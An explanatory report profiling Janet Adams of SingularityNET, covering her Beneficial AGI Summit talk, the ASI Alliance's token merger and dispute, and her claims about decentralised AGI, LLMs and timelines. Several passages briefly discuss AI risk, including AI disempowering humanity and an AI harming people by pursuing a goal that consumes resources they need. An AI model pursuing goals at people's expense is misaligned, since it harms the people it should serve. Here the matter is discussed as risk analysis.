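# Janet Adams at the Beneficial AGI Summit and SingularityNET's public events

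## Who is Janet Adams, and what is SingularityNET?

Janet Adams is a former banking executive who joined SingularityNET in 2021 and has represented it in public as its chief operating officer. SingularityNET is a project to build artificial intelligence as capable as people, and eventually more so, without letting any single company or state own it. To do this it relies on blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin. Adams has run the organisation, while others, above all its founder, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, are responsible for the science. She spoke at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City in early 2024 and has spoken at several technology and crypto conferences.

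### AGI, blockchains and decentralised AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a human can. "Narrow" AI does only one kind of job, such as playing chess or spotting card fraud. Researchers disagree on a more precise definition of AGI. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, Goertzel settled in 1991 on "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments", and later decided that the field could do without a crisp definition.

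The disagreement has become more important since then. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought it had. The AGI Society, a research association that Goertzel also leads, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Adams often talks of winning "the AGI race", which is already over if Huang is right, but there is no agreement on what would count as the end of it.

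A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept by many computers, with no single owner. The computers follow common rules for adding entries, so people who don't know each other can do business without a bank or company in the middle. Blockchain projects usually issue a token, a digital unit that people can trade on exchanges, spend inside the project and often vote with. Each token normally carries one vote, so one large holder can outvote thousands of small ones.

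Decentralised AI is AI whose development, computing power and governance are shared among many independent parties. In *SingularityNET COO Champions Decentralization to 'Win the Artificial General Intelligence Race'*, Adams told the crypto journalist Leah Waters that its software is open source, contributors build it, the community governs it, and big firms such as OpenAI or Microsoft do not own or control most of it. A project can have some of these features without the others. For example, it can publish all its code and still run on one firm's servers, or spread its computing over thousands of machines while a handful of token holders decide every vote.

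### SingularityNET and Hyperon

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017. It runs an online marketplace where developers publish AI services and charge for them, and it issued its own token, AGIX. The idea is much older than the crypto industry. In the late 1990s Goertzel worked on Webmind, a system meant to run a large population of AI agents across the internet. Goertzel says he was already considering decentralised control then, as a way to keep early AGIs away from central owners with narrow goals. The computers and networks of the time could not support such a system.

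Alongside its marketplace, SingularityNET supports a research programme called OpenCog Hyperon. Its approach is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit logical rules and stored knowledge. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text. It stores what it learns as billions of numbers, in which nobody can simply look up a fact. Hyperon keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a vast web of linked statements. Programs written in MeTTa, a language built for this purpose, work on that web by matching patterns. To find the temperature outside, for instance, a program supplies a statement with a blank where the number should go, and the system returns whatever fills the blank. MeTTa programs can also be stored in the Atomspace, so in principle the system can inspect and rewrite its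 own code.

Goertzel and colleagues propose wrapping an LLM so that the rest of the system can query it like any other part of the store, which would make it a "neural lobe" of a larger mind. In 2023, one contributor, Alexey Potapov, named two main challenges: getting the web of statements to hold as much information as an LLM takes in, and avoiding the brittleness of older symbolic AI, which tended to fail in situations its hand-written rules didn't cover. At the time, the developers had tested a distributed version of the store on five servers, with 300 million items and simple algorithms running on top.

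Their criticism of LLMs has aged badly. In 2023 they wrote that LLMs struggled with the systematic reasoning that new mathematical theorems require. By September 2026, the AGI Society listed a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The society also cited OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Hyperon may still prove useful, but it is now harder to argue for it on the ground that LLMs cannot do this sort of work.

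The link between Hyperon and blockchains is looser than SingularityNET's publicity suggests. Goertzel supports the link for political reasons. He argues that as AI approaches human level, decentralised infrastructure makes it less likely that any one party will gain autocratic power over it, and he offers the internet and Linux as models. But he and his colleagues also write that Hyperon can run perfectly well on ordinary central server farms, without the blockchain tools. Even if the research succeeds, somebody will still have to choose to run Hyperon on decentralised infrastructure.

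### Adams's career and duties

Adams told Waters that she spent half her banking career managing technology projects worth $200 million across seventy markets, then moved into regulation and became global head of conduct at HSBC. "Conduct" means how a bank treats its customers, including whether it sells them things they need or takes advantage of them. She was also head of AI at TSB, a British bank. From 2017 to 2019 she took a master's degree in AI. She wrote her thesis on the safe use of AI in banking and gave presentations on the subject to European regulators. She came across Goertzel's work in 2018.

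An undated speaker biography, Mondo.NYC's *Janet Adams*, adds that she founded "the industry's first Conduct Framework for AI" for financial services and, in 2019, an informal group of women executives concerned about what AI would do to women's jobs, particularly in developing countries. The word "first" is promotional and deserves some caution, but the general picture is consistent. Adams came to a crypto-AI project with a regulator's vocabulary of customers, fairness and safeguards, which is an uncommon background in the crypto world.

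Adams told the business site TechRound in a 2025 interview, *Founder of the Week*, that she did not start SingularityNET. She said she joined because she wanted to keep AI from being "monopolised or misused". She came from a large bank with clear rules and ranks, and found it jarring to move to a flat organisation where influence depended less on title. In response, she introduced a management system of small teams, or "pods", which she says was still thriving four years later. No outside assessment of the system is available.

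Adams gave the clearest description of her job when she told Waters that she was Goertzel's "right-hand woman" and responsible for "everything outside AGI". That covered narrow AI, cloud computing, blockchain, engineering, finance, business development, partnerships, marketing and operations, as well as helping to launch new companies. A second speaker biography, Future Blockchain Summit's *Janet Adams*, has much the same list and adds investment, payments and Deep Funding, SingularityNET's programme for community backing of new projects. It also lists her as co-founder of four ventures, Zarqa, Cogito Protocol, Rejuve Biotech and Jam Galaxy. In July 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, appointed David Taylor as chief marketing officer for both organisations (ASI Alliance, 2025). Adams still counted marketing among her teams in the interview with Waters, which seems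 to date from later that year, so Taylor may have reported to her.

When Adams speaks at a conference, she has direct responsibility for what she says about partnerships, products and the running of the organisation, but she is passing on her colleagues' judgement about whether Hyperon will reach AGI. The 2023 Hyperon paper lists fourteen authors, and she is not one of them. She told Waters that the AGI work "can be super mathematical and complex".

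It is uncertain whether Adams was still chief operating officer in late 2026. An unofficial copy of SingularityNET's "About" page, stored in March 2026, lists only two executives, Goertzel and the chief financial officer, Mario Casiraghi. TeamDay's *Janet Adams*, a machine-generated profile, still gave her the title in June 2026, but the software that produces such profiles can keep repeating an old biography for a long time. She may have left, or the website may have stopped listing the post. There is no known announcement of a departure, and the last good evidence that she held the job is the interview with Waters.

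### The ASI Alliance

Adams also calls herself a co-founder of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. SingularityNET announced the alliance in March 2024 with two other crypto-AI projects: Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which ran a system for exchanging data. Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive, and Fetch.ai's founder Humayun Sheikh became its chairman. The partners planned to pool their technology and replace their three tokens with one called ASI. Bruce Pon of Ocean Protocol spoke for the plan as a director of the alliance in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger*, a 2024 Fetch.ai post.

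The partners used Fetch.ai's existing token, FET, as the base instead of creating a new one, and let holders of the other two tokens exchange theirs at fixed rates, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. A holder could convert 1,000 AGIX into about 433 FET. Conversion was voluntary, and each foundation kept its own governance. A fourth project, CUDOS, which rents out computing power, joined in the autumn of 2024 after a community vote. As of mid-2026, exchanges still traded the token as FET because the partners had never finished renaming it, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*.

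Ocean Protocol left the alliance on 9 October 2025, with immediate effect. By then holders had converted about 81% of its OCEAN tokens to FET. Ocean first said that it wanted its own funding and a token whose supply it could shrink by buying units back and destroying them. It then accused SingularityNET and Fetch.ai of large token sales and of trying to force it to convert a treasury that it regarded as independent. The board of Superintelligence Alliance, the company behind the grouping, took the preliminary view that Ocean was in breach of contract, blamed it for a fall in the token's price, and suspended the exchange of OCEAN for FET. Sheikh said he would pay for a class action on behalf of FET holders who had lost money.

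It is unclear whether the litigation has been settled. Datawallet describes it as unresolved in mid-2026, while Own Your Mind's *Fetch.ai / ASI Alliance*, a short investor's profile, reports a settlement and the return of 286 million FET. Neither is a strong source. The ASI Alliance's members are Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS.

The split explains why SingularityNET's later publicity changes the list of the alliance's founders. SingularityNET Foundation's *DeAGI & Cocktails*, an undated invitation to an evening in Lisbon with Goertzel and Adams, says that SingularityNET and Fetch.ai "joined forces with CUDOS" and established the alliance in 2024. It omits Ocean, a founder, and replaces it with CUDOS, which joined later. The invitation almost certainly dates from after October 2025. Earlier that year, Adams had told TechRound that Ocean was among the original partners and that CUDOS was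 a "later addition". She had also called the alliance living proof that people go further together, a claim undercut by events over the next few months.

### Where the information comes from

Nearly everything on record about Adams comes from people with a reason to be friendly. Conference organisers print speaker biographies to sell tickets, and SingularityNET and the alliance write their own announcements. Waters and TechRound let her answer at length in their interviews and rarely press her. DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* contains Goertzel's account of the alliance's blockchain, and the site that published it files it as research "content", not news. The Block reports news, but discloses that its majority owner invests in crypto companies. Datawallet writes for people deciding whether to buy the token, which in June 2026 stood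 about 94% below its March 2024 peak. Everyone who holds the token also has an interest in optimistic announcements.

Such sources are good evidence of what Adams said and what titles she used, but much weaker evidence that the claims are true. Where the claims can be checked, the results are mixed. Adams told Waters that ASI Chain, the alliance's planned blockchain for AI agents and her main project at the time, would have a public test version by the end of the year and a full launch in the first half of the next. By mid-2026, according to Datawallet, the public test had not started and the full launch had moved to late 2026 or early 2027.

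She also said that more than two million agents were running on the alliance's platform. *Beyond the Token Merger*, by Hayes, reports that an audit in early 2026 by the researchers Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha found a little over 36,000 active agents on the network. Hayes appears to be an automated writer, so the figure may be unreliable. Much of the gap may arise because the larger totals seem to include every agent ever registered.

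## What did Adams do at the Beneficial AGI Summit?

Adams gave a 20-minute talk on AI regulation on the first morning of the Beneficial AGI Summit, which ran from 27 February to 1 March 2024 at the Hilton in Panama City. No recording of the talk has surfaced. She also gave an interview at the summit about whether AI could make more ethical decisions than people do. Her role beyond this is unclear. She may have helped to organise the summit, but that is only an inference from her job.

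### The event in Panama

SingularityNET organised the summit with TrueAGI, a company that Goertzel also headed. According to the Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda*, talks and panels filled the first two days, and the last two were for an "unconference", where participants propose and run most of the sessions. Subjects included AGI hardware, economics, transhumanism and human consciousness. There was yoga before breakfast, and a singing robot performed at the closing party.

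The Beneficial AGI Summit organisers later counted 1,149 registered attendees, with 175 in person, from 22 countries, and 970 online, which is four short of the total. They also counted 52 speakers and 24 sessions. The online stream was free, and some people who registered may not have watched it, so 175 is the better guide to the size of the event. If most of the speakers attended in person, they made up more than a quarter of the in-person attendees.

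At least eleven people on the programme for the first two days, including Adams, had a title at SingularityNET, the host. Two ventures that she is credited with co-founding also took part. The chief executive of Rejuve Biotech sat on a panel and led the yoga, and Jam Galaxy featured at the closing party. *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024), the fullest published account of the summit, praised the lack of "overt corporate presence". There may well have been no salespeople, but this was still largely one organisation's event. David Wood is an adviser to SingularityNET and spoke at the summit in Panama, and the account appeared in Mindplex, the organisers' magazine.

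The unconference seems to have been a success. Attendees who compared it with the next summit's widely agreed that the Panama one was "truly memorable", according to Mindplex's *Five of the Best* (2025). Adams isn't on the programme for those two days, although one panel returned to her subject and was scheduled to discuss how government regulation was likely to constrain and guide progress towards AGI. She could easily have joined the informal working groups without anyone recording it.

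### Why the organisers put "beneficial" first

Goertzel helped make "AGI" a standard term. Several people proposed the term independently between 1997 and 2002. Goertzel used it as the title of a 2005 book and has had a leading role in an annual AGI conference since 2008. The conference is mainly about which combinations of hardware, software and data are most likely to produce a general intelligence.

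The Panama organisers wanted to discuss which approaches would produce an AGI that is good for humans and other sentient beings, including any that come into existence as AGI develops. According to Wood and Angelica, the event was officially called the Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference, but during the planning the organisers came to feel that they needed something more decisive and settled on "BGI", for beneficial general intelligence. They also broadened "architecture" to cover relationships between people as well as between machines, which explains how the programme could include sessions on both enlightenment and computer chips.

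The new name implies that several kinds of AGI are possible and that builders can choose a good one. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to make any AGI safe would say that builders don't have that choice. The organisers included that view in the programme, but most sessions were about reaching a good outcome. A few months later, *Advancing AI Governance* (Baruo, 2024) summarised a SingularityNET post that described the participants as aware of the risks but not overly obsessed with them. The post also acknowledged that the event had not managed to bring its many perspectives together.

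### Goertzel's use of d/acc

In his opening address, Goertzel summed up his approach as "d/acc", a term he took from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin had introduced the idea three months earlier in a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the full phrase is "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants to favour those more useful for protecting people than for attacking them, such as air filters, early pandemic detection and secure software. "Decentralized" means that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority.

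Buterin defends the combination by dropping one part at a time:

- **Without acceleration**, society gives up the benefits of technology, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.
- **Without decentralisation**, everyone depends on a central authority that is often itself the source of the danger.
- **Without defence**, many parties hold powerful technology in a world where attacking is easier than protecting. Buterin expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes over for good.

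Goertzel told the summit that the "d" stood for both "defend" and "decentralize". He wanted to accelerate progress towards BGI while taking "decisive and imaginative measures to defend against negative potentials", and to decentralise AGI so that no narrow group could control it. Unlike Buterin, who wants to accelerate the defences, Goertzel wants to accelerate general intelligence itself, with defences alongside. He might answer that a well-designed AGI would be the best defence, but that would depend on getting the design right.

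Buterin has since criticised a position much like this one, though he did not name Goertzel or SingularityNET. In 2025 he wrote that many people excited about "decentralized AI" pay too little attention to defence, and that their approach has no good answer to the risk of AIs disempowering humanity as a whole. He also accepted that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow dangerous work, and he set out the regulation he would support if the risk were high and time short. He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that needs fresh approval every week from three international bodies.

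The Panama audience liked both of Goertzel's d-words, but Wood and Angelica noticed "wide uncertainty about what they implied". There is no sign that Adams used the term herself. She spoke about what governments were doing.

### Her talk on regulation

Adams's talk, "Overview of the Regulatory Landscape for AGI", was scheduled for 10.50 on 27 February, straight after a 45-minute panel on the risks and benefits of AGI. The panel included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. After a coffee break, Jerome Glenn, who runs the futures research group The Millennium Project, presented an international study of how the world might govern AGI. The organisers therefore gave a good part of the first morning to risk and governance, though they had Adams, their own chief operating officer, cover the law rather than a lawyer or a regulator.

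Wood and Angelica confirm that Adams spoke, which the agenda alone can't establish. In two sentences about her, they report that she reviewed laws around the world on AI that is biased, misconfigured or used for destructive purposes, and that the takeaway was that "little valuable progress has been made so far". This may have been Adams's conclusion, or it may have been Wood's own impression of her talk and Glenn's together, since Wood had just reported that Glenn was struggling to interest the United Nations in AGI. It would therefore be wrong to quote the takeaway as her words.

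The title mentions AGI, but the problems in this summary are mostly those of ordinary AI. A bank's lending software can be biased or badly set up without being close to human-level intelligence. Adams knew such problems from her years in banking regulation, so her choice of material is not surprising. There was also very little law about AGI for her to review, which may be the simplest explanation for the gloomy takeaway. A poor opinion of governments suits SingularityNET, which offers decentralisation as another way to keep AI in check, though the opinion could still be right.

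The organisers streamed the main sessions, so a video of the talk may still exist. It would show which countries she covered, what she thought they had got wrong, and whether she recommended anything, none of which is on record.

### The law at the time, and since

Nobody listed the laws that Adams discussed, so what follows is background rather than a reconstruction of her talk. In its 2024 survey of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis focused on the European Union, the United States and China as the leading governments in the field.

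At the time of the summit, the EU's AI Act was nearly finished but not yet law. The European Commission had proposed it in 2021, with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. During negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include LLMs. The final text was published in July 2024, five months after the summit, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable.

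The United States had no comparable law, though President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. According to LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, Congress had more than 80 AI-related proposals before it in the first half of 2024. China had moved faster than either, with binding rules for public generative AI services in force since August 2023.

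By late 2026 AI regulation had changed a good deal. The US government had rescinded the executive order, as IAPP's *Like Day and Night* (2025) noted. China had added to its rules, including a requirement to label AI-generated content from September 2025. The EU had its law but had postponed some of the most demanding parts. The deadline for many high-risk uses moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The amendments that delayed it also eased the burden on smaller organisations and tightened the restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Act will not apply in full until 2028.

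Some critics think the EU's problem is too much law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. "Little valuable progress" was a fair summary in February 2024, when the main Western law was still a draft. It is harder to defend for Europe now, though it still fits the US federal government fairly well. Even in Europe, the high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, and the Act comes closest to addressing AGI in its chapter on general-purpose models.

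### Could AGI be more ethical than people?

Adams was more hopeful in her Panama interview, where she said that AGI could make more ethical decisions than humans, provided its training data reflected the whole world's population. She also commented on SingularityNET's rivals.

The condition makes sense as a remedy for a well-known fault. A system that learns mostly from data about one group of people tends to serve other groups badly, and a bank that lends on its advice will treat some customers unfairly. Adams treated bias as a central ethical problem in both the interview and her talk, which had covered laws on biased AI.

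But representative data would not be enough to make an AI ethical. People everywhere have prejudices, and an accurate sample would include them. People also disagree about right and wrong, so someone would have to decide whose view counts when, for example, most of the world holds one opinion and a persecuted minority holds another. And a system can learn exactly what people consider right without being disposed to act on it. Many AI safety researchers worry most about this last problem, and more representative data doesn't obviously help with it. Adams may have had answers to these objections, but a conference interview is a poor place to give them.

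### Did she help to organise it?

No known document names Adams as an organiser of the Panama summit. The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023), an announcement from one of the sponsors, names two members of the organising committee, Glenn and José Cordeiro. Both belong to The Millennium Project, which was telling its readers about its own people, so the omission of Adams is little evidence that she wasn't an organiser.

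Adams's job suggests that she was involved in the summit, which was SingularityNET's main public event of the year. As chief operating officer, she ran the operations, marketing and partnerships teams, all of which a four-day conference with sponsors and a livestream needs. Haley Lowy, who moderated the risk panel, worked in marketing at SingularityNET, presumably in a department that answered to Adams. However, Adams may only have approved a budget, and there is no evidence that she chose the speakers or the themes.

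Later documents don't show what Adams did either. In August 2024 SingularityNET said that a new "BGI Collective" would play a significant role in organising the next summit, but Baruo's summary of the plan doesn't mention her.

### The Istanbul summit

The second summit took place in Istanbul from 21 to 23 October 2025, and there is no evidence that Adams spoke at it. The Beneficial AGI Summit's *BGI 25* lists twelve keynote speakers, and another version of the event's website has a slightly different list, but neither includes her. She is also not among the five speakers featured on the registration page, SingularityNET's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*.

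Lists like these are weak evidence, because organisers draw them up in advance and leave out most of the panellists. One includes Trent McConaghy, a co-founder of Ocean Protocol, but Ocean Protocol left the ASI Alliance twelve days before the summit opened, so he may not have attended.

Accounts written afterwards don't mention Adams either. Mindplex published two, the attendee's report that praised the Panama unconference and Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), by someone who watched online. Both writers covered only the sessions that interested them. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) names just three other participants from the summit's own circle: Goertzel, Cordeiro and Wood. Adams could have sat on a panel or worked behind the scenes for three days without giving any of these writers a reason to mention it. This question should be easy to settle, unlike the one about her Panama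 talk, because SingularityNET put recordings of all three days online.

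## What has Adams argued at Web Summit and other conferences?

There is no known record of Adams speaking on stage at Web Summit, which runs large technology conferences in Lisbon, Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere, though several of her colleagues have. She has made her arguments at other conferences, in interviews and in an article. Her main message changed little between 2023 and 2026: AGI is close, it will be immensely powerful, and no narrow group should own it. She has also claimed that SingularityNET can reach AGI first, which has become much harder to believe.

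### Web Summit in Rio and Lisbon

Alexey Potapov, SingularityNET's chief AGI officer, spoke at Web Summit Rio in April 2024 with Vita Potapova, who manages the Hyperon project. When an audience member asked whether AGI could "kill us all", Potapova replied, "I definitely think that there is a possibility," according to Web Summit's *It is inevitable that AGI will be a sentient being* (2024). She thought people could reduce the risk by developing AGI together. Potapov agreed, and said a worldwide ban would be very difficult. Web Summit's Rio page about AI lists Potapov among past speakers but not Adams, though it shows only ten people, so her absence means little.

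The Lisbon conference ran from 10 to 13 November 2025, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk. On the last day, the ASI Alliance released early developer versions of Hyperon and ASI Chain. Its announcement quotes Goertzel but not Adams. Goertzel gave a talk that morning about making music with a robot singer, he said in Web3 CMO Stories' *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI at SingularityNET*, a podcast recorded at the conference.

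Adams was probably in Lisbon that week too. She and Goertzel hosted an evening reception there. The SingularityNET Foundation's invitation is undated, but it leaves Ocean Protocol out of the alliance's history, while the invitation to an ASI Alliance reception in Paris with the same title still includes it. This suggests that the Lisbon reception took place after Ocean left the alliance, most likely during Web Summit week.

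The programme included a fireside chat between Adams and Brittany Kaiser, chief executive of AlphaTON, on whether AI innovation and sustainability can "go hand in hand". They planned to cover shared computing power, green infrastructure and data privacy. There is no known account of the conversation. The event was SingularityNET's own, so it doesn't show that Web Summit invited Adams to speak.

### "Ethical by design"

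In an interview with Silicon Luxembourg at the TNW Conference, a technology event in Amsterdam, Adams gave her fullest explanation of how SingularityNET would make an AI ethical. The interview is undated but probably took place in June 2023. Adams said the race of the year was to build a "ChatGPT killer" that combined a language model with explicit logic. Her speaker biography for WebX 2023, a conference in Tokyo, describes Zarqa, a SingularityNET venture to build such a system, as recently created.

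She said that SingularityNET's algorithms are "ethical by design", meaning that their makers intend them to benefit humanity. Because the algorithms use explicit logic as well as neural networks, people can program ethics into them, and they can check themselves against a "world model", a store of knowledge about the world. Millions of people would then train the system over a blockchain, which would bring in many different ethical views.

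The point about intentions doesn't establish much, because nearly every AI company says it means well. The world model is a more substantial idea. If a language model wrongly wrote that a drug was safe for children, a system with a reliable store of medical facts could catch the error. But knowing the facts doesn't make a system good, any more than understanding banking makes a person honest.

That leaves the millions of trainers to supply the values, and somebody has to settle their disagreements, which is also a problem for her Panama remarks about representative data. Adams was still making this case in late 2025, when she told Waters that AGI's decisions should reflect "the broadest possible range of human input", but neither interviewer asked her who would settle those disagreements.

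### Three dangerous owners

In October 2023 Adams spoke to a reporter at the Future Blockchain Summit in Dubai for Cointelegraph's *How decentralization can mitigate 'dystopic' artificial intelligence risks* (2023). She worried that if Big Tech, the military or a single government owned AGI, each would use it for the purpose it already has, which is profit, warfare or political control respectively.

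Goertzel made a similar argument in Lisbon two years later. He told Web3 CMO Stories that a single company might use an AGI only to make money for a few people, and a single country might use it only to dominate the others. He added that even loving and wise owners would not be safe, because somebody could bribe or kidnap them for the source code. This strengthens the argument because it no longer depends on the owner being greedy or aggressive.

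Adams also admitted in Dubai that nobody can fully predict how an AGI will behave. An unpredictable AGI might disobey a community, not just the three owners she named.

Adams repeated her argument about ownership in an opinion piece the following summer. *This is everything you need to know about artificial general intelligence* (Adams, 2024) argued that AGI should be "controlled by no one person or organisation and enjoyed by everyone". She also wrote that there was no right or wrong method of building it and that "it will just be about who can create this first", but she described SingularityNET's mission as developing AGI "in the safest way possible". Adams did not say whether she would prioritise speed or safety when the two conflict, as they could if a rival were about to launch and SingularityNET had not finished its tests.

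### Ancestors and the Terminator

In a profile published in October 2025, Adams said that AGI was one to three years away and that AIs might love humans as their ancestors. She also passed on Goertzel's view that there was a 0% chance of a "Terminator" scenario, in which machines turn on humanity.

An estimate of zero is extraordinary for a technology whose behaviour, as Adams herself had said, nobody can fully predict. It is also hard to reconcile with Potapova's answer in Rio. Goertzel may have meant only the films' plot, in which machines set out to exterminate people. But an AI could do enormous harm without hostility, for example by pursuing a goal that used up land or energy that people need. Someone could completely rule out the films' scenario and still think this kind of harm quite likely.

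The remark about ancestors is a hope based on an analogy. People tend to love their parents and grandparents because they grew up with them, and because evolution favoured creatures that cared about their relatives. An AI has no such history, so its designers would have to find another way to produce the affection. Even then, affection might not be enough, since plenty of people love their parents but ignore what they want.

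### Are language models unfit for serious work?

Adams made a more commercial argument at the Global AI Show in the United Arab Emirates. The best source is TeamDay's *Why 95% of AI Pilots Fail* (2026), a machine-written summary that quotes her talk at length. The recording has not surfaced. The summary misspells CUDOS as "Kudos", so the quotations may contain small errors too.

Adams said that industries "in which you can't afford to make a mistake" cannot effectively use LLMs for any serious processing. Her examples were finance, education, healthcare, aviation, manufacturing, and oil and gas. LLMs sometimes "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts. She argued that neuro-symbolic systems can reason and can explain themselves "in a way that regulators can approve".

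Her years in bank regulation make this one of her better arguments. If a bank refuses someone a loan, a system that follows explicit rules can list the facts it used and the rule it applied, such as a limit on debt as a share of income. An LLM can also write a convincing explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. But if the rule-based system relies on a neural network to read the applicant's documents, and the network misreads a salary, the system will give a clear explanation of a wrong decision.

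Adams supported her case by quoting an MIT report's finding that 95% of generative AI pilots "show no measurable ROI", or return on investment. The Information's *AI Agenda Live Recap*, which is sponsored content, acknowledges that some people dispute the figure. It also attributes many failures to poor adoption, privacy problems and badly chosen uses. These causes have little to do with hallucination, and a neuro-symbolic system could fail for the same reasons. A pilot with no measurable return may also have been useful in ways that nobody measured.

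Goertzel was more positive about LLMs in Lisbon. He said they are not AGI and do not generalise well beyond their training data, but could still automate "a vast percentage of the human economy" because most jobs consist of repeating what somebody has done before. He advised people building applications to get as much out of LLMs as they could. His position and Adams's are just about compatible if high-stakes work is a small part of the economy, but the industries Adams listed make up a large part of it.

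By late 2026 her claim was too sweeping, although LLMs still made plenty of mistakes. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are hard tests, but nobody should let a system with these scores run an oil refinery unsupervised. The refinery could still have an LLM draft a maintenance plan for an engineer to check, since checking a plan usually takes less time than writing one. Adams's own article praised AI in breast cancer screening, where a mistake can be fatal.

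### The best evidence for her view

The strongest support for neuro-symbolic AI comes from the LLM companies. OpenAI, for example, says it used Astra to formalise and verify another model's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for an ordinary program, called a proof checker, to test every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker will reject every bad attempt, however many the model makes. Programmers use the same method to prove that software has certain properties, such as never crashing in a particular way.

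This is close to what Adams described at TNW. A neural network makes suggestions, and a symbolic system that does not hallucinate determines which are right. She was correct that LLMs benefit greatly from an external check.

However, the companies got this benefit by connecting LLMs to proof checkers, without needing Hyperon or a new kind of mind. Proof checkers work only where people can state exactly what they want. Nobody can write "treat the customer fairly" in a form that a checker could verify, so the method helps much less with the ethical problems Adams cares about than with mathematics.

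### The Gulf states

Much of Adams's campaigning has taken place in the Gulf. She has appeared at the Dubai summit and the Global AI Show, and her biography places Zarqa in the Middle East. In February 2026, on The Future of Money's *Are World Models the Future of AI?* (2026), she discussed how the region, and the UAE in particular, could lead in AI and crypto. The topics listed in the podcast's notes also include why decentralised AGI might beat Big Tech and how world models could unlock "superhuman capabilities". The notes give no details of the role Adams wanted the UAE to play, but the full interview is on YouTube.

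Adams had listed a single government among three dangerous owners of AGI, and at the Global AI Show she again warned against AGI in the hands of "government powers". A state could pay for data centres and research without owning the resulting AGI, and Adams may have had this kind of arrangement in mind. But governments that spend large sums on a technology usually expect some say over it. SingularityNET also has business interests in the region, which gives her a reason to be polite about its rulers.

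### Ten times a year

Adams told Waters that AI's capabilities were growing "roughly 10x every year" and could be 1,000 times greater in three years. At the Global AI Show she went further, saying that AI would be "a thousand times smarter than today". In both cases, she did not specify what quantity was growing.

The claim that AI will become ten times smarter each year is most plausible if it refers to the length of the tasks that an AI can complete on its own, which the AGI Society includes among the proposed measures of progress. If this grew tenfold a year, an AI that can do an hour's work today could do about six months' work in three years. That would transform the economy, though "a thousand times smarter" would still be an odd way to describe it. The claim can't refer to test scores, because Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and no later model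 can score ten times higher. It could refer to the computing power that companies use to train their models, but ten times the computing power does not make a system ten times as intelligent.

The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. Tenfold annual growth, which means doubling about every 3.6 months, gives a total of 1,000 after three years. Fivefold growth gives 125, and threefold growth only 27. All three rates would feel extremely fast to anyone living through them, so an impression of speed is not enough to justify the 1,000.

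Adams cited a tenfold yearly improvement in AI to argue that no single company could keep up by hiring teams and setting budgets, while tens of thousands of developers working together on a blockchain could. But most of the progress that impressed her came from companies organised in the way she thought inadequate. If AI really has been improving that quickly, this is evidence that the traditional way of organising research works well.

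### Is AGI close, and are rivals "years behind"?

In her 2024 article, Adams relayed Goertzel's belief that AGI could arrive as early as 2027. In October 2025 she estimated that it was one to three years away, which means between October 2026 and October 2028. TeamDay attributes the same range to SingularityNET. Neither forecast has turned out wrong so far, and both look more reasonable now than they did to many people at the time.

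Whether these predictions come true will depend on how AGI is defined. In 2024 Adams described it both as the moment when computers "can outsmart humans" and as the ability to take knowledge from one setting and apply it in others. A test called ARC-AGI-3 examines the second by putting an AI into unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaving it to work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

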